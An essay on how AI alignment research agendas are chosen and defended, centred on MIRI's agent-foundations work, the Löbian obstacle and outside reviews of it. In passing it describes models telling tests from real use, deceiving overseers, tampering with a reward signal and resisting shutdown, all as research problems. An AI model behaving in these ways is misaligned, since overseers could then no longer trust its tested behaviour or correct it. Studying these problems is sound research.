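# How AI alignment research agendas are chosen, defended and abandoned

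## What is an alignment research agenda, and why is it hard to tell whether one works?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The field is needed because developers train large language models rather than writing out the rules they follow. Developers train a model first to predict huge amounts of text, and then to produce answers that people or other models score highly. The result is a neural network made of billions of numbers, and its makers can observe what it does much more easily than they can explain why. An answer that only looks good to the scorer earns the same score as one that is good, so the system may pick up a goal or habit that its makers never wanted, which may show only in situations that training did not cover. In chatbots, this usually leads to flattery or invented facts. Many alignment researchers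 worry more about later systems that are capable enough to act alone for long periods and to get bad work past the people who check it.

A research agenda is a stated set of problems and methods, with an argument that solving those problems would help reach a larger goal. In practice, the boundaries between agendas are blurry. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, sorted the work of the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 agendas, loosely grouping work that had similar methods, similar aims, or a shared circle of leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are clearly defined, such as the "circuits" work of the AI company Anthropic, which analyses networks piece by piece. At the other extreme is what Arb calls iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model until its outputs look right. It has no leader, and the people doing it hardly think of it as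 an agenda, yet Arb guesses that it occupies more than 500 full-time staff. Many of the other agendas have fewer than ten.

### The parts of an agenda

An agenda has four parts, though its supporters do not always write all of them down: a picture of what future AI will be like, a problem that such AI would pose, a formalism or method for working on the problem, and an argument for how the results would lead to safety, which people in the field call a theory of change. An agenda's founding formalism is the mathematical or conceptual framework in which it first states its problems. The choice matters because it settles early on which questions look like research rather than casual discussion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for instance, chose logic and decision theory.

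One agenda that Arb lists is building lie detectors for language models. Researchers who pursue it expect future systems to be neural networks much like present ones. The problem is that such a system may state things that its own internal computations mark as false. One possible method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers collect activations from true and false statements and train the probe to separate them. They argue that developers could then catch a deceptive model before releasing it.

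Any one of these can fail while the other three hold:

- The picture fails if later AI runs on a different kind of computing machinery. Probes may then have nothing familiar to attach to, and another agenda on Arb's list starts from exactly this worry.
- The problem fails if false statements are not where the danger lies. A system can do plenty of damage with true statements and careful omissions. Researchers in this area do not even share a definition of deception, since some require intent and others only a statement that the model represents as false.
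- The method fails if the probe has latched onto something that merely accompanies falsehood in the training examples, such as a hesitant tone.
- The argument fails if developers use the detector as a training signal and end up with models whose lies it misses, or if they see the warning and release the model anyway.

A paper reporting a very accurate probe provides evidence about the method but almost none about the other three. Most published alignment results are of this kind.

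### Why feedback is weak

Researchers wrote most of the older agendas before the systems they were worried about existed, so they had nothing to test. They now run experiments on capable models all the time, which helps a great deal, but it is still unclear how well success on today's models predicts success on later, more capable ones. Optimists can argue that methods which work now will keep working with modest repairs, so alignment gets feedback much as any other branch of engineering does. Pessimists can argue that dangerous behaviour appears only once a system can recognise and defeat the checks on it, so success before that point is almost no evidence of success afterwards. Most researchers fall somewhere between these views. Experiments on present models can't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether their results will carry over to more capable models.

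At least one finding supports the pessimist. Some models can already tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. When such a model passes a safety test, it may be well aligned or it may have recognised the test.

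Bad results are also hard to interpret, and they may be only weak evidence of a problem. Researchers have built many scenarios in which a model deceives its overseers or hides what it can do. Critics cited by Arb Research call these scenarios "artificial and contrived" and suspect that the model is continuing a drama, as it would any story with an obvious villain.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress. In interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from what happens inside it, some people judge progress by whether researchers understand the network better. Others judge it by whether researchers can do something useful with it, as measured on a proxy task, which is a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. People using different standards can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same year's papers. The forum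 post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the second standard on the grounds that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside the model, are judged against methods that skip that work, and are left with whatever beat the benchmark, whether or not it explained anything. Supporters of the second standard reply that, without a test, understanding is easy to imagine and hard to verify.

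Assumptions about difficulty cause a similar split. Arb tags each agenda with a "target case", the range of difficulty in which the work is supposed to help. Iterative alignment depends on many optimistic assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model without practice and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. At the other extreme, the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work aims at the worst case. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the text of Arb's review, estimates that this work has between one and ten full-time researchers. Their current goal is a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs from its internals and is certifiably at least as accurate as running the network on many samples. Outsiders could check whether the researchers had met this unusually clear standard, but meeting it would establish a result about neural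 networks. Whether that result would make anyone safer depends on the last part of the agenda, the argument, and someone who expects the easy case may see little need for a certificate.

Some critics reject the goal as usually stated. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a question about governance, and that it is a mistake to ask whether a system is aligned in the abstract instead of whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". On that view, a technically perfect lie detector might not help with the main problem.

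### Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage

Alignment researchers commonly call this condition "pre-paradigmatic", a term they borrow from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* popularized the modern use of "paradigm". In the narrower of Kuhn's two main senses, a paradigm is a concrete piece of past science that a community accepts as its model, such as Newton's *Opticks*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and serves as the standard for judging proposed answers. Kuhn called the steady puzzle-solving that follows "normal science".

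Kuhn (1962), in *The Route to Normal Science*, describes the study of light before Newton, when the field had no paradigm yet. One school held that light was particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third that it involved something the eye gave out. Each school focused on the effects it could explain best and explained the rest with ad hoc fixes or left them for later. Without common ground, writers felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books they responded to rival schools as much as to nature. People collected facts almost at random because they had no reason to think one more relevant than another. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists, but he considered the sum of their work "something less than science".

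In Kuhn's account, the stage ends when one school solves a problem that its rivals also care about, and does it impressively enough to attract the next generation. The profession then ignores the remaining holdouts. Kuhn noticed that the winning school had usually concentrated on one part of the evidence because of its own preconceptions. His main example is the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin. He quoted Francis Bacon with approval: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." This is some reassurance to researchers who have chosen a narrow agenda for reasons that outsiders find weak, but it is limited, because Kuhn was explaining the success of schools that won. A school that concentrated on the wrong part of the evidence would have seemed much the same to its own members.

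### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page from the agent foundations group Dovetail, applies the term to alignment in general and to agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making). It says that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but that they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Arb's 70 agendas make the first claim hard to dispute. The second is more doubtful. It may hold among people who work on agent foundations, but researchers across the wider field have different target cases and problems, and LaCroix would not accept Dovetail's list.

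Interpretability is the best candidate for an exception. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, was never pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited almost everything from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of minds as networks. It inherited the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. It also inherited methods. Neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off part of a network for the same reason. The standard for a publishable finding carried over too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 AI researchers reported one that responded to Donald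 Trump.

The parallels are real, but Sharkey concedes that the conclusion depends on how one classifies interpretability. As a branch of machine learning, it could "very validly" count as pre-paradigmatic, since its researchers are still struggling to win recognition and establish agreed facts there. Sharkey also thinks the inherited paradigm has served neuroscience rather poorly. So one can accept the whole argument and still say that interpretability lacks a *good* paradigm for the questions that matter to safety, which is probably what most people meant by "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers also disagree about what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its several meanings to a division within the interpretability community between an older group from language processing and a newer one.

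Another objection is that Kuhn's terms mislead when applied to alignment. Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, where people without a common framework may not agree even on what an explanation is. Alignment aims to make something that works, which puts it closer to engineering or medicine, and engineers are comfortable using several approaches at once. Kuhn gives this objection some support. When he linked the founding of journals and learned societies to a field's first paradigm, he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to serve an outside need. Critics also object to what some people conclude from calling alignment pre-paradigmatic. In Kuhn's account, schools converged after one of them produced a result that the others could not ignore, yet some people conclude that alignment researchers should spend their time explaining their frameworks to one another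 until a common one emerges.

The term "pre-paradigmatic" describes agent foundations fairly well and interpretability less well, but it doesn't help anyone choose between agendas in either case, and people can keep using it to excuse a lack of results. Kuhn's account of how the pre-paradigmatic stage ends seems the most useful part of the dispute, because it suggests judging an agenda by whether it has solved anything that people outside it already wanted solved.

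### The groups and their strategy updates

Seven groups supply most of the documented cases.

- MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and became known for agent foundations.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a programme called Superalignment in 2023 to work on controlling systems smarter than people.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, with safety and interpretability teams of its own.
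- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models and has invested heavily in interpretability.
- The Alignment Research Center is a small nonprofit, founded by Paul Christiano, that does theoretical work.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, began with experiments on language models and later turned to getting useful work out of AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers.
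- Ought, another nonprofit, studied whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small ones.

Much of what outsiders know about these groups' choices comes from strategy updates, public statements in which a group explains what it will work on next and why. They are good evidence of what a group was prepared to say it believed on a given date, before it knew how things would turn out. This is useful because people who recall a decision years later tend to remember having had better reasons. An update also commits the group to expectations that readers can later check against events. The most valuable updates contain admissions. A nonprofit gains little by telling its supporters that its main line of work has failed, so it deserves more belief than one reporting that all is going well.

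Published updates on an agenda are self-reports. Nonprofits often write them for donors, sometimes in the middle of a fundraiser, when it is much easier to call the work "promising but slow" than "stuck". The stated reasons tend to be intellectual and rarely include personal ones, such as two senior people no longer getting along. Companies pose a different problem, because writing an update requires a single view to report, and a company may not have one. In December 2025, Arb Research entered "None" under OpenAI's public alignment agenda and said the company is difficult to treat as one agent.

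The worst gap in the record comes from groups that stop work without saying why. A group that changes course has a reason to explain itself, while a group that runs out of money or interest usually stops posting. Arb keeps one list of organisations that are active but published nothing that year, and another, called the "Graveyard", of those it knows to be inactive. According to its *Methodology* page, the team used only public information, mostly captured work that was far enough along to write a paper about, and checked with people from most of the quiet agendas for anything it had missed. Any history that relies on strategy updates will therefore overrepresent groups that write about their decisions. MIRI, whose staff have written at length about their own doubts, will take up more room in it than a company team that was quietly dissolved in a reorganisation.

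Outside surveys can fill in only some of this. Most of Arb's reviewers were not specialists, and they spent about two hours on each entry, with language models doing part of the sorting. In a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one group it covered reported that its entry listed three of the group's outputs under invented titles and cited a critique that did not exist.

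## Why did MIRI start from logic and decision theory?

MIRI gave up its original purpose before it turned to mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong once he looked into it carefully, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem, which it called "Friendly AI". In those early years he threw out about ten theories before publishing one, *Creating Friendly AI*. He later called that one "horrible" too, in an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) published as an edited transcript.

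From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people who cared about threats to human survival and about reasoning well. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in rationality. By early 2013 it had handed both to other organisations and had only research left, so it had to decide what kind of research to do.

### The reasons given in 2013

After dozens of hours of planning, and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI could still have chosen to study strategy, meaning how AI is likely to develop and what anyone might do about it. It could also have worked on what it called the "philosophy problems" of Friendly AI, which nobody yet knew how to state clearly.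 It chose the "math problems", which somebody could state clearly, for three main reasons:

- Good strategy research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not catch up because the experts had left most of their thinking unwritten. Philosophy had much the same drawback.
- MIRI thought it had a comparative advantage, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else on the technical side.
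- Mathematicians would work on a crisp problem whether or not they cared about AI risk, whereas readers of a strategy paper had to accept several contested assumptions first. Within hours of MIRI posting one draft result, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on it.

Mathematics was also cheap to try. Four people at a workshop in November 2012 had come up with a new probabilistic logic, and MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

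Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, gave further reasons in the October conversation. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build a friendly system. He also thought technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" (people of higher general intelligence), whom he could then interest in strategy. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it".

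These reasons are mostly about who would join, what they would cost and who would notice the work, and hardly at all about whether the mathematics would make an AI safe. That is sensible for a small nonprofit, since an agenda can't progress without people to work on it. But Gowers's comment showed only that a result interested a mathematician, and MIRI itself argued that mathematicians could take an interest without thinking the problem important. Academic attention could therefore grow without the agenda getting closer to its goal.

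The intellectual case was that hard questions tend to move from philosophy to mathematics and then to engineering. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* illustrates this with causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what, Judea Pearl and others worked out the mathematics in the 1990s, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data. The post also warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering. Some very sophisticated thinkers, for example, announced that the problem of induction had been solved by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the evidence and favours the simple ones. For subtle reasons, it had not. A group that picks its formalism early risks making the same mistake with every problem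 it formalises.

### How MIRI picked its problems

In *MIRI's Approach*, a post published during MIRI's summer fundraiser, executive director Nate Soares wrote that researchers should choose problems by asking which ones they still couldn't solve if the whole task were much easier (MIRI, 2015). This usually meant imagining that they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. MIRI uses the term "unbounded analysis" for working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power.

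Soares then kept the problems that passed three filters. They had to be tractable, meaning mathematicians could make progress on them at once, and uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them anyway. They also had to be critical, meaning people could not safely leave them for an AI to solve, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Soares considered these filters uncontroversial, but not the claim that the opening question generates problems whose solutions will help whatever design AI ends up having.

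Soares supported his case for theory with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate. Instead of using capacitors, as a human designer would have, one solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested their designs in a simulation containing only the features they thought relevant, they would not have anticipated this solution, because they would not have simulated the radio. Soares concluded that testing a smarter-than-human system is essential but not enough, and that its builders also need to understand why its search should turn up only acceptable solutions.

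### The diamond problem

Soares said that nobody knew how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter connected to robotic factories. The goal involves no ethics, and diamond can be defined exactly as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four others.

He compared this with a task that people could solve by brute force. In this task, an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It would drop the hypotheses that disagree with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers that they predict will score best. No real machine could run this program, but it works in theory. It is a limited version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical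 model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The box has to be indestructible because the program is designed only to maximize the score. If the program could break the box open, its best plan would probably be to do so and set the score to the maximum.

When the goal is to make diamond, no box gives the machine a score, so it has to model the world, predict what would follow from each plan, and count the diamond in each predicted future. The brute-force method fails at this last step because each of its hypotheses is an opaque program that outputs predicted observations, with nothing in it labelled "carbon". A supervisor could press a reward button whenever diamond appeared, but the machine would then aim to get the button pressed, and it could tamper with the button just as it could with the box.

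Labelling the carbon once would not be enough either. The machine might start with a model made of atoms and later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, which are themselves disturbances in quantum fields. Its goal is still defined in terms of atoms, which are no longer basic in its best theory. It needs a way to identify diamond in the new theory, and nobody could specify one, even for a machine with unlimited speed and memory.

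### From "no program" to "confused"

Any program that works on an ordinary computer also works on a Jupiter-sized one. So if nobody can write the diamond program for the huge computer, nobody can write it for an ordinary one, and better hardware will not help. People must be missing an idea. In MIRI's language, they are confused about what the task is.

Soares illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a calculating machine moves by necessity from each step to the next, and no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could complete that search, and a machine did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what kind of work the machine had to do. Soares made a similar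 claim about Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations of probability, but he gave too little history to show whether such successes are typical.

The argument shows that someone who cannot state a solution that assumes unlimited computing power cannot state a practical one either. But it does not rule out that engineers could train a system that does the job without anyone being able to write down how.

Readers raised versions of this objection under the post. Jacob Cannell argued that modern machine learning is a field of approximations, more like computer graphics than classical computer science, and that researchers judge its techniques by experiment because the best ones are too complicated to analyse. He also suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder to think about, since a model extrapolated far into the future becomes enormously complex. He pointed out that children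 start with small models and learn about the world and values together. Soares replied that spare computing power can't hurt, because "you can always just… not use it".

Another commenter had a better answer to that, which was that the assumption directs attention to the wrong problem. An agent like AIXI can use a single true model of the world, so its designers worry about what happens when that model no longer contains carbon atoms. A real system would keep many models at different levels of detail and switch between them as needed, so its designers would instead have to work out how to keep the levels matched up. They would need to solve that problem to get a capable system at all, so if the commenter is right, the diamond problem fails Soares's own "uncrowded" filter.

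Soares replied to Cannell with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Pearl's graphical models later replaced a whole class of these heuristics with something principled, even though the builders of expert systems could have said that the world is messy and only complicated heuristics would ever work. Soares expected more such tools. If he asked a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world, he expected to hear an explanation of the algorithm, but he allowed that Cannell might expect to hear that it was just a big neural network, trained for a long time. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were displacing them almost everywhere.

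Cannell was right about the technology. A developer of today's language models would have to give something close to the second reply. Soares feared that people would build powerful systems whose world-models nobody could inspect, so this weakens his argument less than it seems to. It does weaken the claim that the tools would be useful under any architecture, because a theorem about how an ideal agent should represent carbon doesn't help much with a network that has already learned to represent it differently.

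### The four problem areas of the 2014 agenda

MIRI had published the problems a few months earlier in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which split alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, giving it good goals, and making sure it helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought reliability offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately, and they divided it into four areas.

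**Realistic world-models.** This area includes the problem of identifying diamond when an agent's theory of the world changes. It also covers a flaw in Solomonoff induction, which assumes the predictor is outside the world and receives data through a channel. A real agent is part of the world and runs on hardware that its own actions can change. Nobody had formally stated the prediction problem such an agent faces, let alone solved it.

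To choose well, an agent has to compare what would happen under each available action. But a deterministic program will take only one of them, so it has to work out what would follow if its own fixed calculation had come out differently. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal decision theory holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, although the copy is bound to make the same move. A better theory would account for that link, but it would have to define what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the program's choices only 98% of the time.

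**Logical uncertainty.** Suppose a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle ignorance about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may have the full blueprint but no time to work through it. Such a reasoner needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive starting point, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then showed that no program can even approximate it. MIRI's main later success, logical induction, came in this area.

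**Reasoning about successors.** Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would build a system that improves itself or designs a better one. The outcome would depend on how well the first system judges its successor. It can't judge by working out everything the successor would do, because a successor it could predict that fully would be no smarter than itself. They named the problem "Vingean reflection" after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own.

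The rest of the agenda dealt with learning human values and designing agents that do not resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein used nearly the same filters as Soares's 2015 post, plus one more. They wanted "focused" problems, whose solutions would help people build aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory. They answered that a flawed method of reasoning might be good enough for a capable system but not for an aligned one, so ordinary research might never fix the flaw.

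### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known problem in the agenda concerns an agent that accepts only proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), after two MIRI workshops had refined the work. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, explains trust here as being able to prove that whatever a successor concludes will be true.

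The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs, so for any statement P there is another statement, "T proves P". Löb's theorem is as follows:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P" for a particular P only when it can also prove P, even though it seems harmless to believe that whatever you can prove is true. To see why, assume that T proves this conditional.

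1. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one can write a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves S, then P". And because a computer can check a proof mechanically, T also proves that it proves S. Combining the two, T proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
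3. Together with the starting assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves S, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify that it has done so, and by step 3 it therefore proves P.

If P is a plain falsehood such as "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose an agent runs a power station and acts only when it has a proof in T that the action keeps the reactor safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent knows that T proves the safety of any action the successor takes, but to approve the handover, it needs to conclude that the action is in fact safe. T therefore has to prove, for each action the successor might take, "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves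 that only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every possible action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including switching off the cooling pumps. The agent could still check each action in advance, but then it would have no use for a successor that can think of things it can't. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be able to reason, "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well", but an agent of this kind can't take that step.

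One repair is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor. Call the basic system T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. A parent using T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, but each successor must use a weaker system than its parent. An agent that starts with T5 can therefore have a line of only five successors, the last of which uses T0 and cannot approve any successor by this method. This works poorly for an AI that people expect to improve itself thousands of times. Adding the assumption "everything *I* prove is true" does not help, because it creates a new system that has the same difficulty with its own proofs.

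Löb's theorem can also be useful. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues used it to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. This conditional can itself be proved from the code, so by Löb's theorem "both cooperate" is provable. Both programs therefore cooperate, and a program that defects can't exploit either of them.

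The obstacle may not matter much for real AI. One commenter under Soares's post thought that MIRI brought such paradoxes on itself by giving its imaginary agents unlimited resources. That can't be the whole explanation, because there is now a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time. The insistence on proof is harder to defend, since practical agents work with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same difficulties had reappeared in early probabilistic logics. Progress since then has been slow. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. The 2025 paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

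### The October 2013 conversation

Three outsiders questioned MIRI's whole approach before the agenda existed. Holden Karnofsky co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. They met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on October 27. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

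They disagreed first about evidence. In the summary MIRI (2014) published after all five had approved it, Steinhardt's view is that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee, but only under the conditions it covers. If you draw a thousand good items at random from a barrel, you can be confident that the next one from the *same* barrel will be good. But a real-world run after ten thousand successful simulations is a draw from a different barrel, and the conditions change again when an AI becomes much more capable. His example was a system that has always made people happy because that was its only way of making them smile, but that switches to producing smiling faces directly once it can.

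Steinhardt and Amodei found this far-fetched. They thought a system with so crude a picture of happiness would fail long before it became dangerous, and Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might tend to go together. Yudkowsky replied that the system in his example fully understood the difference, and its programmers had misread its goal. A system can correct its false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions ("reality bites back"), but a wrong goal produces no comparable feedback. This was probably the best argument either side made, and it still applies: when a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is not a representative sample of its behaviour elsewhere. But this is an argument against relying on behaviour alone, and it gives no particular support to mathematical logic.

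Yudkowsky wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning, not about the world. He said first-order logic was a bad fit for the environment, which an AI would have to handle with probabilities. He most wanted proofs about the core that controls self-modification, because a small chance of error on each change adds up. Muehlhauser compared this approach to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add backup hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars rovers work because space is simple ("there's not that much stuff"), and that the method would not work in messier settings.

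The two sides were closer on learned components than they had expected. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision module, trained by Google with statistical methods, inside a friendly AI. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the module supplied beliefs rather than decisions. He was nervous about a learned system choosing policies, particularly policies about how to rewrite itself.

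Yudkowsky thought that safety had to be part of the design from the start. Some parts of a design built for safety could use almost any component, he thought, but nobody could add safety to a powerful system that was already finished. He guessed that specifying the goal would be 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent would be building everything else rigorously enough for the goal to survive self-improvement. Muehlhauser agreed, but conceded that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

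Steinhardt instead saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add safety to an AI. Building it in from the beginning needed the least technical work but the most outreach, because someone would have to persuade the AI's developers. This left a gap in MIRI's plan, since MIRI had just cut back on outreach and Yudkowsky had little hope of handing results to an unconcerned project at the last minute. His results would help only developers who had shared his worries all along, and he saw no such project.

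Karnofsky objected to the timing. He thought the problem was extremely hard, so he wanted to leave much of it until researchers had better AI tools and could experiment on real systems. Yudkowsky answered that by then there might not be time, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. Amodei thought the crux was transparency, meaning how easily people could see what an AI was doing internally. Yudkowsky agreed that if transparency turned out to be easier than he expected, the whole problem would be too, but he was not optimistic, because AI researchers had always put performance first. He had a weaker grasp of where the field was going. When he said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?", Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

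Steinhardt assumed that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because any safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said that he had never thought so, and that the eventual theory of AI would quite possibly avoid it altogether. He valued it because it was a "crisp" problem about self-reference that other people could start on, and he had nothing else as crisp to offer them. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, but thought he meant that the obstacle was small, not that there might be no obstacle at all. If a well-informed critic could so badly misunderstand why MIRI worked on its most famous problem, mathematicians who came for the puzzle had little chance of knowing how loosely it was tied to safety.

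Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what someone else wants. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky doubted this, and expected to have to solve at least half of each problem before anyone else would take it on. Karnofsky had meanwhile pointed out that they had not yet discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was good. They spent much of the remaining time discussing a new example, an agent that has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt thought the easy version of this problem was nearly solved and that it was too early to work on the hard version. Soares and Fallenstein included the problem in the agenda the following year as the "shutdown problem", alongside the Löbian obstacle.

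## How did outside reviewers judge MIRI's agenda, and how did MIRI defend it?

After their 2013 conversation with MIRI, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had not decided whether its agenda was any good. In 2016 they had to judge the agenda because a grant depended on their view. By then Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made risks from advanced AI a priority. Its four technical advisors for the decision were Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah.

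### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to assess because its work often belonged to no academic field and few people were clearly qualified to review it. It therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection (a system's reasoning about its own reasoning). Two advisors reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews, two for each paper except the one on reflection, for which Open Philanthropy could find only one suitable reviewer. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

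This was a serious effort, but the sample of work was odd. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because its money would pay for new hires, and it wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had worked on. MIRI thought most highly of the fifth result, logical induction, but had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed it themselves, without outside reviewers.

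The reviewers mostly thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on reflection, in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs. Their software supports a line of successors of any length, like the one from T5 down to T0, provided the user accepts strong enough assumptions about infinite sets. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the outside reviewer's guess that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. One advisor called the reflection paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" for safety because they expected real agents to rely on heuristics rather than proofs.

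The reviewers thought much less of a paper on predicting the results of ever-longer computations. One thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in "a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and thought MIRI had not written one. The two also disagreed about how new the problem was.

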